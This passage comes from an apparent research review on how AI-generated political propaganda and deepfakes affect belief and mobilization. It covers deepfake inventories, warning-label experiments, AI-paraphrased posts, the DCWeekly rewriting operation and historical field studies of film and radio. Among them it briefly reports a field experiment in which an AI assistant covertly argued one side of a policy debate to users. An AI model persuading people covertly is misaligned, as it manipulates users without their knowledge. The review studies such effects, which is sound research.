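Those who did talk may have made themselves sound more scrupulous than they are. Interviewees chose whether to be named and reviewed their quotations before publication. The concern for reputation that might keep a consultant from using deception would also give him a reason to deny using it. The team interviewed no creators in Taiwan and few ordinary viewers anywhere, so the conclusion about how propaganda affects people relies largely on professionals' opinions. One researcher coded all the interviews, which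 kept the coding consistent but didn't test whether another researcher would have coded them the same way. The fieldwork ended in June 2024, when convincing video was much harder to make than it is now.

India may be unusual, too. *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley, 2026) draws on 93 interviews about how political elites use AI in Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey, all countries with weakening democracies. It found that local political, economic and social conditions shaped this use more than the technology's capabilities did, and that elites added AI to their existing propaganda methods, such as bots and cheapfakes. If Indian creators are open about using AI because of legal risk, a ruling party that controls the prosecutors has much less reason to be open about it.

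### Sorting the examples that people noticed

Inventories avoid the problem of self-flattering interviewees. Wack and colleagues examined 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election and sorted them by whether they were realistic and whether they showed their subject in a good light. They call the four types fanfakes, foefakes, darkfakes and glowfakes:

- Fanfakes, which are unrealistic and positive, made up 43.5 per cent. Several showed Trump with P'Nut, a pet squirrel that became a conservative cause after officials put it down.
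- Foefakes, which are unrealistic and negative, made up 34.8 per cent. A picture of an opponent as Darth Vader would be one.
- Darkfakes, which are realistic and negative, made up 11.6 per cent. An invented recording of a candidate discussing a bribe would belong here.
- Glowfakes, which are realistic and positive, made up 10.1 per cent. They might show a politician giving a fine speech that never took place.

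Unrealistic items therefore made up 78.3 per cent of the sample. The percentages correspond to 69 items rather than 70, and only eight of those were darkfakes. Wack and colleagues found that people were no more likely to use newer AI tools than older editing methods to make darkfakes.

The result seems to confirm what Daepp and colleagues heard in India, but the two classifications measure different things. Daepp and colleagues ask whether the creator made the use of AI obvious, while Wack and colleagues ask whether the scene looks realistic. A lifelike video of a candidate with Jadoun's watermark on it would be obvious under the first scheme and realistic under the second, while a picture of an absurd event that its creator passes off as a photograph would be hidden under the first and unrealistic under the second. Either an obvious use of AI or an unrealistic scene can make content openly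 artificial, so neither scheme alone gives the share of content that is openly artificial. Neither scheme measures how believable viewers found the content, because researchers classified it without asking them.

The sample comes from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, described in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024). The compilers look for items that have gained public attention, starting from English-language news reports about prominent deepfakes and following links to other articles and posts. At first they left out audio without pictures, which excluded cloned voices on the telephone.

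This collection method could produce Wack and colleagues' result even if realistic smears were common. Imagine an election with 100 cartoonish fakes and 100 realistic smears. Everyone can recognize the cartoons, so all 100 enter the database, but journalists expose only 13 of the smears. Smears then make up 13 of 113 entries, or 11.5 per cent, although they were half of what people made. Smears could also be overrepresented, if journalists seek out sinister deepfakes and ignore yet another picture of Trump as a superhero. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* cites scholars who complain of that skew in reporting on AI and elections. Nobody can correct the percentages without knowing how often each type escapes notice.

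An older inventory has the same weakness. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reviewed the cases that WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024 and found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. This share can't be compared directly with Wack and colleagues' 78.3 per cent, because Kapoor and Narayanan judged intent rather than realism. They also counted chatbots' wrong answers to voters' questions, which are not propaganda, as non-deceptive uses. They acknowledged that WIRED's list might have many gaps, and found that it included a video with a hired actor that WIRED had mistaken for AI.

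For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they also estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars, which suggests that AI helped their makers little. In the 2024 US election, by one count they cite, cheapfakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. Their review now mostly describes the situation in 2024. A few hundred dollars is trivial for one fake, but not for each of the hundreds of videos that some people now publish on YouTube.

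### Sampling without waiting for the news

Researchers can avoid relying on journalists by collecting everything posted in a given place and running a detector on it. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) gathered 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit during the six days around the vote. Their detector flagged 5.9 per cent of the images as AI-generated. The rate was highest on X, at 7.9 per cent. Another AI model then sorted the flagged images into seven categories by apparent purpose.

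Livernoche and colleagues describe most of the flagged images as benign or non-political, though those two categories total 49.4 per cent. The rest were defamatory, conspiratorial, hateful, promotional or fabricated to look like real news. Flagged images accounted for only 0.5 per cent of all views on X, and politically harmful ones for 0.1 per cent.

The realistic fabrications were relatively rare, but they drew more views than most other categories, apart from the benign and non-political images. A count of items would give them little weight, although they may have misled more people than the far more numerous insults. View counts are also a poor measure of effect. A cartoon seen by 200 committed people could send 50 of them to a rally, while a fake news photograph with a million views might change nothing. The Canadian data do not record what people did after seeing the images.

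Detection errors are a fairly small problem here. In a check on 1,220 images from the same platforms, the detector correctly identified 99.2 per cent of the real ones and 77.9 per cent of the fakes. At those rates, the true share of AI images would be about 6.6 per cent, and roughly one flagged image in eight would be genuine. The study's omission of video platforms is a bigger problem. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) describes channels that reached millions of people before YouTube removed them. The 0.1 per cent figure could not have included those views.

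*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* covers what US candidates themselves put out. The researchers started with 12,977 candidates who stood between 2023 and 2025 and collected the websites, X posts and emails they could find for them. AI detectors flagged 7.6 per cent of 29,996 text samples and 6.1 per cent of 104,562 images. AI use rose over the period, and challengers used more of it than incumbents. The researchers found no AI disclosure from either the candidate or the platform in 505 X posts with flagged images, and they found only one notice among the campaign websites.

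American campaigns appear to do the opposite of what the Indian creators described, partly because the researchers looked for explicit statements that AI was used. A picture of a candidate riding an eagle is openly artificial without such a statement. Much of the flagged material was also ordinary website text. A campaign that posts a chatbot-drafted policy page without saying so hides its use of AI, but the page doesn't depict an invented event, and it isn't openly artificial like the cartoon leech.

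The image figures need more caution than the Canadian ones. The researchers tested their detector on 340 images, half of which an earlier study had labelled as AI-generated. False alarms made up 5.2 per cent of the whole test, so the detector wrongly flagged about one in ten of the 170 ordinary images. With the same false-alarm rate on campaign images, it would flag more than 6.1 per cent of them even if none were AI-generated. It also missed about a third of the AI images in the test. The true level could therefore be well above or below the estimate, and some of the 505 undisclosed images may be ordinary photographs with no AI use to disclose. The increase over time is more credible, because a constant error rate would not produce one.

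### When viewers take fakes for real

Several cases from 2026 suggest that many propagandists still try to deceive people. Early in the year, a man sprayed Representative Ilhan Omar with vinegar at a town hall meeting. Fake photographs soon showed her smiling beside him, sometimes with a wad of cash in her hand. Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* reports that Ted Howze, a former congressional candidate, posted one as proof that the attack was staged. Most commenters thought the picture was real, a few said it looked AI-generated, and others couldn't tell.

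Mother Jones calls the pictures cartoonish and hard to believe, and a researcher sorting them by plausibility might well have classed them as unrealistic. People who already suspected Omar had less trouble believing them, though commenters under one partisan's post are not a representative sample of the public. An inventory's count of unrealistic fakes may therefore include some that deceived the people their makers hoped to reach.

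Viewers can't detect other fakes just by looking at them. During an immigration crackdown in Minnesota, the White House published a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest, altered to show her in tears. The alteration was easy to prove because Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, had already posted the original. Mother Jones notes that it would otherwise have been difficult to detect. A fake therefore has a good chance of staying out of every database if the original is never made public.

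YouTube channels that imitate news programmes deceive in a different way. Tani (2026), in *The AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia*, reports that in January Trump reposted two clips falsely claiming that Walmart was closing hundreds of shops in California. The clips came from a channel that posted mostly sensational AI-generated videos. Governor Gavin Newsom's office says its work with YouTube since then has led to the removal of more than 700 accounts. Tani observes that some commenters don't seem to realize or care that AI assembled such videos.

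A viewer may know that the presenter is synthetic and still believe that Walmart is leaving, much as people believe a weather forecast read by a computer voice. This kind of propaganda can therefore deceive people even when its use of AI is obvious. A test that measures only whether viewers can spot AI would miss whether they believe the false claim.

Other channels make more accurate claims but misrepresent who is speaking. Semafor's *Paid actors, AI writing* found that several supposedly independent commentators were hired actors reading formulaic scripts, apparently written by AI or with its help. The Next Web reports that in an analysis of 622 transcripts from such channels, most of the underlying claims matched real reporting. Ross, Steel and colleagues (2026) describe a network of accounts that posed as Albertan and promoted the province's secession from Canada. Its AI avatars and paid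 American voice actors frequently mispronounced words and misunderstood the politics they were discussing. The researchers could not establish who ran the network or why. A fact-checker who examined only individual claims could pass many of these videos, even though they misled viewers about who was speaking.

AI-generated videos can have very high view counts, but these are a poor measure of how many people the videos reached and a worse one of how many they fooled. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes channels that left chatbots' editing suggestions in their video descriptions. Five of the channels had synthetic presenters behind digital news desks. Indicator identified 24 channels, devoted largely to AI-generated courtroom and police footage, with a combined total of over 1.7 billion views. Political Wire's *Russian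 Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of fabricated clips of Robert De Niro, Cher and other celebrities attacking Democrats.

Surveys provide better evidence of belief. For NewsGuard's *Reality Gap Index*, the polling company YouGov asks a representative sample of 1,000 Americans whether false claims circulating online are true. In August 2025, 35 per cent believed that AI-generated photos and videos of Trump were authentic, and another 38 per cent were unsure, according to beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans in 2025 Believed False Claims*. These figures show that a successful fake can mislead about a third of Americans, but they do not describe a typical fake, because NewsGuard picks claims that have already spread widely.

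In another poll, in October 2026, 43 per cent of US voters said AI advertisements had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty 2026, *Scripps News poll*). That number is hard to interpret because some respondents may have meant a few seconds of confusion, and anyone who still believed a fake would have had no reason to say yes.

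## Experiments on fakes that viewers know are fake

Some viewers believe synthetic propaganda is real, but polls and comment threads provide little evidence about the rest. Someone who recognizes a fake might dismiss it, or might still think a little worse of the person it shows. If nearly everyone dismisses the fakes they recognize, believability is a reasonable measure.

Measuring how much of a fake's effect survives a warning takes three groups of people: one that sees the fake without a warning, one that sees it with a warning, and a control group that sees nothing incriminating. Suppose that, compared with the control group, the fake raises suspicion of its target by 10 points without a warning and by 4 points with one. Then 40 per cent of its effect has survived. Without the control group, a researcher can tell that the warning helped, but not how much of the effect remains.

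### Fake confessions with a warning attached

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) point out that earlier experiments on deepfake warnings had no such control group. They ran three experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance.

In Experiments 1 and 2, Americans watched a one-minute video of John Carter, an invented local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar. He admits taking a bribe and, according to the transcript published with an earlier version of the paper, *Seeing is Believing*, says the police won't find the money because it is in a safety deposit box in Jersey. The researchers had put another actor's face on the man who spoke the lines. In the control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely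 not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

Experiment 1 had 175 participants. Those who saw the deepfake after a warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video" gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. The difference was 0.96 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of experiment. The warned viewers also thought him less suitable for public office, by about the same margin.

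Some of the 275 participants in Experiment 2 saw the deepfake without a warning, which makes it possible to measure the warning's effect. The average rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with one and −0.29 in the control group. Relative to the control group, the video therefore had about 37 per cent as much effect with the warning as without it.

Another group in Experiment 2 got only a generic warning that deepfake videos exist. It lowered the guilt rating almost as much, to 0.73, without making participants any more likely to think that this video was fake. A researcher who measured only whether people spotted the deepfake would have missed this effect. The generic warning also lowered the rating for a genuine recording of the confession, from 2.18 to 1.49, so it probably made people warier of video in general.

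In Experiment 3, 223 people in the UK watched an AI-generated video in which Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer, admits that somebody saw her eating a burger. Among participants who received no warning, 87.5 per cent thought the story was true and cited the video as a reason, compared with 56 per cent of those who received one. The experiment had no control group, however, and even without a video, people may find it easy to believe that a vegan once ate a burger.

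### Viewers who accepted the warning

A person who sees a warning may not believe it. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore looked separately at warned participants who said the deepfake was fake. The averages for the remaining warned participants can be worked out from the published figures. For Experiment 2, the table combines participants who got the generic warning with those who got the specific one.

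| Average guilt rating | Warned, thought the video was fake | Warned, did not think so | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.87 (52 people) | 0.87 (23 people) | −0.40 (confession inaudible) |
| Experiment 2 | 0.43 (47 people) | 1.11 (27 people) | −0.29 (confession inaudible) |
| Experiment 3 | 0.67 (30 people) | 1.60 (20 people) | 2.00 (real video, no warning) |

In Experiment 1, people who thought the video was fake were as ready to find Carter guilty as people who did not. In Experiments 2 and 3 they were less ready to do so, but about half still gave the video's content as a reason for thinking the person guilty. The groups are small, and participants sorted themselves into them by what they believed, so differences between the columns may reflect the sort of people in each group as well as their beliefs. In Experiment 2, the gap between those who accepted the warning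 and the control group was 0.44 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.85, so the real gap could be close to zero.

Some of these people also probably didn't *know* the video was fake. The scale for that question ran from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", and the group who accepted the warning seems to include anyone who answered "maybe yes". A viewer who thinks a confession may be fake still has some reason to think the man may be guilty.

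A more awkward problem is that Carter is fictional. Clark and Lewandowsky defend their design by noting that few people would call a film character innocent just because the film is fiction. But someone who calls a film villain guilty has no false belief about the world, and participants may likewise have been answering a question about a story in which a man takes a bribe. That could explain why their answers in Experiment 1 hardly depended on whether they thought the footage was doctored. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, although none of the participants' written explanations suggested confusion about what was fictional.

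Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested the same idea with far more people. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in the UK read a briefing about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched an AI-generated woman tell a podcast that she had seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, at the wheel. The control group read only the briefing. In both experiments, viewers who saw a warning were less suspicious of Whittaker than viewers who didn't, but more suspicious than the control group.

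In their second experiment, Spearing and colleagues also had a voiceover introduce the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with convictions for fraud. The witness's reputation affected viewers' answers more than the warning did. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in answers a factor accounts for once other factors are set aside, was 0.103 for reputation and 0.060 for the warning. Even together, the warning and the bad reputation only roughly halved the video's effect.

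The samples were large enough that the remaining suspicion is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may have been reasonable. The warning described the video's content as "likely to be false", so even viewers who trusted it completely could think the accusation had some chance of being true, while the control group had never heard anyone accuse Whittaker. The suspicion helps a propagandist whether or not it is reasonable, because it still leaves the politician worse off.

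### Labels on arguments and labels on pictures

Warning people that a confession is fake gives them a reason to disregard it, but telling them that AI wrote an argument does not. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans were given a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

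The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the low end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the persuasive effect, so the null result is informative. The labels also did not detectably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

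Messages with the AI label gained 1.04 points less support than those with the human expert label, and 1.82 points less once the researchers excluded people who didn't believe the label. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the larger one came close. But older participants responded about 3 points less well to messages with the AI label.

The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, chosen policies on which few people had firm opinions, and described the AI as an expert. A plainer or more sceptical label might have had a larger effect. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. It also cites an experiment in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories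 with a chatbot. Their belief in the theories fell, and fell further when they thought they were talking to a human.

Labels on pictures are closer to synthetic propaganda, since a picture may imply that something happened. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on social media posts with AI-generated images. In two experiments, the labels lowered belief in what the image implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. They also lowered stated willingness to share the post by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on willingness to comment.

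This is roughly what one would expect if some people share pictures for reasons other than believing they are true. Still, willingness to share did fall, so at least some of it seems to depend on belief. Stated willingness is also an imperfect guide to behavior. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes a meta-analysis of 121 randomized experiments comparing AI with human communicators. The AI communicators were less effective at changing people's intentions, but no less effective at changing their behavior.

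### Implausible deepfakes of real politicians

Experiments with real politicians avoid the problem of using deepfakes of fictional ones. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber report experiments on more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands over a week in 2021. American participants saw either a genuine address or a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathize with the Capitol rioters. The Dutch deepfake showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration.

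*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine videos, but opinions of both politicians fell anyway. The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week. Among Americans, seeing the video twice made the damage worse without making the video more believable. The Pelosi video did not make participants more sympathetic to the riot.

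Petrova's title goes somewhat further than these results, because a low average rating does not mean that every viewer realized the video was fake. A minority who fully believed it could account for much of the fall, just as a few believers make the Nigerian letter profitable. The fact-checks are better evidence that the damage did not depend entirely on belief, because they made participants still less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. However, they may have lowered an already low level of belief by too little to affect opinions.

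Ratings fell most among people who had supported the politician beforehand. This is partly due to the outcome measure, because people who already disliked Pelosi had rated her so low that their ratings could barely fall further. If one of them had responded to the video by donating to her opponent, the survey would have recorded no effect. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the theory that propaganda works on people who already lean the sender's way. The experiment did detect supporters cooling towards their own side's politician, which a propagandist may find useful but which is not mobilization.

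*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) compared plausible and implausible deepfakes attacking a prominent Democrat, in an experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries. Participants found the plausible deepfake substantially more credible, but the implausible ones did more damage to the politician, so a campaign that chose its video by credibility score would have chosen a less damaging one.

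The damage could still have come from viewers who believed the fakes. Implausible statements are often more shocking, and a shocking statement can do more harm even if fewer people believe it. Suppose that only viewers who believe a fake lower their rating of the politician. If 60 per cent believe a plausible fake and each of them lowers their rating by 5 points, the average rating across all viewers falls by 3 points. If only 20 per cent believe an implausible fake but each of them lowers their rating by 20 points, the average falls by 4 points. To exclude this explanation, researchers would have to find damage among viewers who were sure that the politician had never said the words.

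### Where realism still makes a difference

*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish experiment in which people were more likely to remember an invented event if the fake was better made. Gillian Murphy and her colleagues asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing deepfakes he could of two Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. They then showed 443 people one of the fabricated stories between two true ones.

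Six per cent of participants said they remembered the event when the fabricated story appeared only as text, compared with 14 per cent when it included homemade audio or video and 25 per cent when it included a better deepfake made with a paid service. Realism mattered a great deal for this outcome, and an openly artificial cartoon would presumably produce very few such memories.

The audio-only version produced fewer false memories than the deepfake made with the paid service, but it reduced willingness to vote for Harris more, by 31 per cent compared with 23 per cent. None of the deepfakes of McDonald affected willingness to vote for her. When the researchers asked participants afterwards which stories were fake, more than three-quarters picked out the fabricated one. A third also picked a true story, so some of that success probably came from general suspicion.

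*Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 333, 355 and 365 participants, using an educational video about viruses. The presenter's face or voice was altered with either ordinary distortions or deepfake software. Visual distortions and deepfake flaws made the video less credible, but in the two experiments that tested learning, viewers learned about as much from it. The information was accurate and the subject uncontroversial, so it made sense for viewers to learn from it despite the flaws. The result is still a reason not to assume that people ignore the content of a video whose presentation they distrust.

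More realistic formats do not always make a falsehood more credible. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) gave 982 Americans false stories about the disappearance of flight MH370 or the Russian invasion of Ukraine, either as text alone or with different kinds of visuals. AI-generated images rarely made the stories more credible than text alone did. Real video taken out of context made the Ukraine story more credible, but not the MH370 story.

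### Text that hides where it comes from

Text propaganda often has no invented scene for viewers to recognize as fake, but they may misjudge how many people are speaking. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested AI-reworded posts, known as AIPasta. They collected posts from two real campaigns, one claiming that Donald Trump's opponents had stolen the 2020 election and one claiming that elites were using COVID-19 to gain power. They had an OpenAI model reword the posts, then showed 1,200 participants either the reworded posts, identical copies ("CopyPasta") or unrelated control posts.

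Neither kind of repetition significantly increased belief in the false claims across the whole sample. But compared with the control group, people who saw the reworded posts thought more people agreed with the campaign's general story, by 1.7 points (interval 0.2 to 3.2). The increase for identical copies was 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

This kind of effect could get the farmers in the valley to march, but the change in the experiment was small. The difference between reworded and identical posts was only 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 2.0, so the experiment doesn't establish that AI was better than copying.

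People who saw identical copies were less willing to share the posts than the control group, perhaps because the repetition looked like a campaign. Reworded posts did not clearly reduce willingness to share, but the direct comparison between identical and reworded posts was again not significant. In analyses that Dash and colleagues had not planned, reworded posts increased belief in the exact claims more among Republicans, who believed them more to begin with, than among Democrats. Perceived agreement also rose more among Republicans. These results fit the idea of a receptive audience, although unplanned subgroup findings often fail to replicate. They also support measuring belief, because receptive people became more convinced.

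Older tests of AI-written propaganda measured only whether it persuades. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles by foreign propagandists with articles by GPT-3. Americans who read GPT-3's articles became more likely to agree with the propagandists' claims. When a person improved the instructions or picked out the best articles, GPT-3's articles were under some conditions as persuasive as the propagandists' own. Much better models have since appeared, so the study is now weak evidence of what AI can write.

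Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied propaganda published by DCWeekly, a Russian-backed website that posed as an American news outlet. The site spread false stories about Ukraine, including one claiming that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from other sites. Then they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with the slant they wanted. Some of the model's notes about that slant ended up in the published text.

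After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period, and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The operators got more propaganda of roughly the same quality, and a test of individual articles would miss that kind of uplift. Other changes at the site around the same time could explain part of the increase. The site depended on readers taking it for a real news outlet, so the experiment is evidence about propaganda that works by being believed.

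Concealing an AI's attempt to persuade people does not guarantee that it will work. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which an AI assistant argued for one side of the debate over universal basic income. Only 44 per cent of participants assigned to this treatment had a conversation in which the assistant made its case. In most survey experiments, by contrast, every participant has to look at the propaganda, and researchers often exclude those who don't pay attention.

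### Cartoons, supporters and actions

None of the experiments above tests anything like the cartoon of the water minister as a leech. Even the implausible deepfakes were realistic videos of a politician speaking. According to Clark and Lewandowsky, most earlier experiments on deepfake warnings used a satirical video, but some never measured whether it influenced viewers. Clark and Lewandowsky doubt that people respond to satire as they do to a serious deepfake. If they are right, the results from Carter's confession may not apply to satire.

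The leech cartoon may influence people differently from a discredited accusation. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep relying on such an accusation because it fills a gap in their understanding of what happened. If Whittaker wasn't driving the car, nobody knows who was. The leech doesn't explain any event, so recognizing it as a cartoon leaves no such gap. If it moves people to act, it must do so another way, perhaps by making them laugh at the minister or showing them that their neighbours are angry too.

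Another limitation is that the experiments on known fakes and labels measured judgements of guilt, opinions of politicians, support for policies and willingness to share, rather than actions such as donating, marching or joining a group. *Beyond Credibility* notes that research on deepfakes has concentrated on whether people find them credible, and that much less is known about whether misleading images change beliefs. The experiments do show that recognizing a fake often fails to cancel its effect, so believability is an incomplete measure. But they provide almost no evidence on whether crude propaganda mobilizes anyone.

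Larger versions of the same surveys would not solve this if the people who might act are rare. Suppose one person in 1,000 is receptive, as in the earlier example of the recruiting organisation, and an openly artificial video raises the share of receptive people who take a demanding step from 20 to 40 per cent. To have a good chance of detecting even this doubling, researchers would need about 80 receptive people who saw the video and 80 who did not, which would require a sample of about 160,000 people from the general public. Each of Spearing's experiments, with 1,250 participants, would have included one or two receptive people.

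Researchers could use far fewer participants by recruiting from a campaign's mailing list, where many members may be willing to act. They could add a realistic fake to the earlier comparison between the leech and a sober leaflet, and record which members turned up at the next march. The result would apply only to people already on the list and would not show how propaganda first reaches such people.

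## Field studies of mobilization and recruitment

Researchers who study whole counties, cities or electorates can include many more receptive people than a survey experiment does, and can count votes, party members or acts of violence instead of asking people what they might do. But they rarely control who sees the propaganda, so they have to find people who missed it for reasons unrelated to their politics. The best opportunities come from media much older than generative AI.

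### A fictional film and the Ku Klux Klan

D. W. Griffith's film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) follows two fictional families through the American Civil War and its aftermath. It portrays Black Americans as predators and the Ku Klux Klan as heroes. The original Klan had disbanded in the late nineteenth century, but a new one formed six months after the premiere and had more than four million members by 1924. In a paper also titled *The Birth of a Nation*, Ang (2023) tested whether the film contributed to this revival.

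The film's slow distribution let Ang compare counties it had reached with counties it hadn't. The three-hour film needed an orchestra and elaborate projection equipment, so distributors took it from town to town for nearly five years. It reached some counties years after others, and never reached many of them. Ang found that counties were four times more likely to have a lynching in the month after the film arrived. Race riots also increased. Screenings of *Mickey*, a hit comedy from 1918, had no similar effect, so the violence probably didn't come just from crowds gathering in town.

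By 1930, 56 per cent of the counties that had shown the film on its tour had gained a Klan chapter, compared with 25 per cent of other counties. That gap could be misleading, because the distributors preferred affluent cities. Ang therefore compared counties that had a cinema in 1914 with counties that did not. The film was much more likely to visit counties with a cinema, and those cinemas predated the film. If cinemas had no other connection with the Klan, any extra chapters in those counties must be due to the film. On that assumption, Ang estimates that a screening raised a county's chance of having a chapter by 66 percentage points.

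Kansas is a check on that assumption because its governor banned the film until the mid-1920s. Having a cinema there in 1914 did not predict a later Klan chapter. Across the country, cinemas that opened after 1918, when the tour was nearly over, did not predict chapters either.

In *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*, Robert Kaestner (2023) calls the analysis ill-conceived and poorly executed, and argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise and fall. Some of Ang's own figures also give reason for caution about the size of the effect. The estimate of 66 points is about twice the raw gap of 31. Ang attributes the difference partly to screenings that newspapers never advertised, and partly to the distributors' preference for places where the Klan recruited poorly. Among counties with low religious membership, the estimate is 101 points, which is more than a probability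 can change. The records also list only five chapters before the end of 1919 and 1,047 by 1925, so other events had years after the screenings to influence where the Klan grew. The violence in the weeks after a screening is easier to connect to the film.

The film's effect on Klan chapters was similar inside and outside the former Confederacy, and in counties with and without earlier racial violence. This is still compatible with the idea that propaganda works on receptive people, because a chapter needs only a small minority of willing men, and nearly every county may have had one. County figures can't show who joined, but there is a hint in surveys from the 1970s. People in counties that had shown the film were more likely to hold extremely negative opinions of Black Americans and less likely to hold moderately negative or neutral ones, while the share with positive opinions hardly differed.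 Ang also found no effect on election results at the time, so a researcher who had looked only at votes would have missed the growth of the Klan.

Ang suggests that the screenings may have helped people with racist views to recognize one another. This fits the larger effect in counties with low religious membership, where people had fewer organisations through which to meet. Members of the new Klan also copied Griffith's fictional Klansmen by wearing white robes and burning crosses, neither of which the original Klan had done. The film may also have mobilized people for a different cause, since Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation Narratives*, found that it increased military enlistment.

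Audiences presumably knew they were watching actors, and the film would have scored low on believability in a survey asking whether the two families had existed. But Griffith insisted that his history was accurate, and reportedly offered $10,000 to anyone who could find a factual error. Many viewers probably left with false beliefs about what happened after the Civil War. The film is therefore evidence that invented scenes can mobilize people, but not that they can do so without deceiving anyone.

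### Radio in Nazi Germany

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares places whose radio reception differed because of terrain and distance from a transmitter. It also uses two abrupt changes in programming. Broadcasters mostly avoided politics until 1929, then favoured the Weimar government and gave the Nazis no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, they broadcast Nazi propaganda. The relationship between reception and Nazi votes reversed when the programming changed, which would not have happened if places with good reception had simply been friendlier to the Nazis all along.

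Radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed between 1930 and 1933. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio, the Nazis' share of the vote would have been 4.1 percentage points higher in September 1930 and 2.9 points lower in March 1933.

Adena and colleagues also counted new Nazi Party members in the 613 districts that had records. Reception made no clear difference to membership in 1932, but in the months after the Nazis took over the radio, more people joined in districts with better reception. They calculate that 58 per cent of those who joined in the first two months would not have done so without radio. This very large estimate rests on an extrapolation to a Germany with no radio at all. Some people may also have joined to get ahead, because they had learned from the broadcasts who was now in charge.

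For the later 1930s, the researchers examined antisemitic letters in the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews before 1942, most of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, a typical difference between cities, deportations were 21 per cent higher and letters 22 per cent higher. Reception had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, perhaps because Nazi officials organized most of that violence.

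The average effects combine opposite responses in different cities. Adena and colleagues separated cities where residents had massacred Jews during the Black Death (1348–1350) from cities that had a Jewish community at the time but no massacre. Earlier research had treated those massacres as a sign of antisemitism that lasted for centuries. In cities with a massacre, the effects of radio were 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In the other cities, the same improvement in reception was associated with 28 per cent fewer deportations and 45 per cent fewer letters.

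This is strong evidence that propaganda can mobilize a receptive audience while alienating others. It is also some of the best field evidence that propaganda's effect depends on whether people believe it. Adena and colleagues think that listeners in the less antisemitic cities recognized the broadcasts as false, thought worse of the regime as a result, and may have become more willing to hide Jews. If they are right, recognizing the broadcasts as false reversed their effect instead of just canceling it. But nobody surveyed those listeners, who may have found the broadcasts repugnant whether or not they thought them false.

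Adena and colleagues also argue that coordination alone can't explain the results, because a signal that persecution would go unpunished should not have reduced it anywhere. That seems right for people who wanted to persecute Jews, but a broadcast that everyone hears might also help opponents of persecution find one another, so the reduction does not rule out coordination among them.

### Friends' pictures on Facebook

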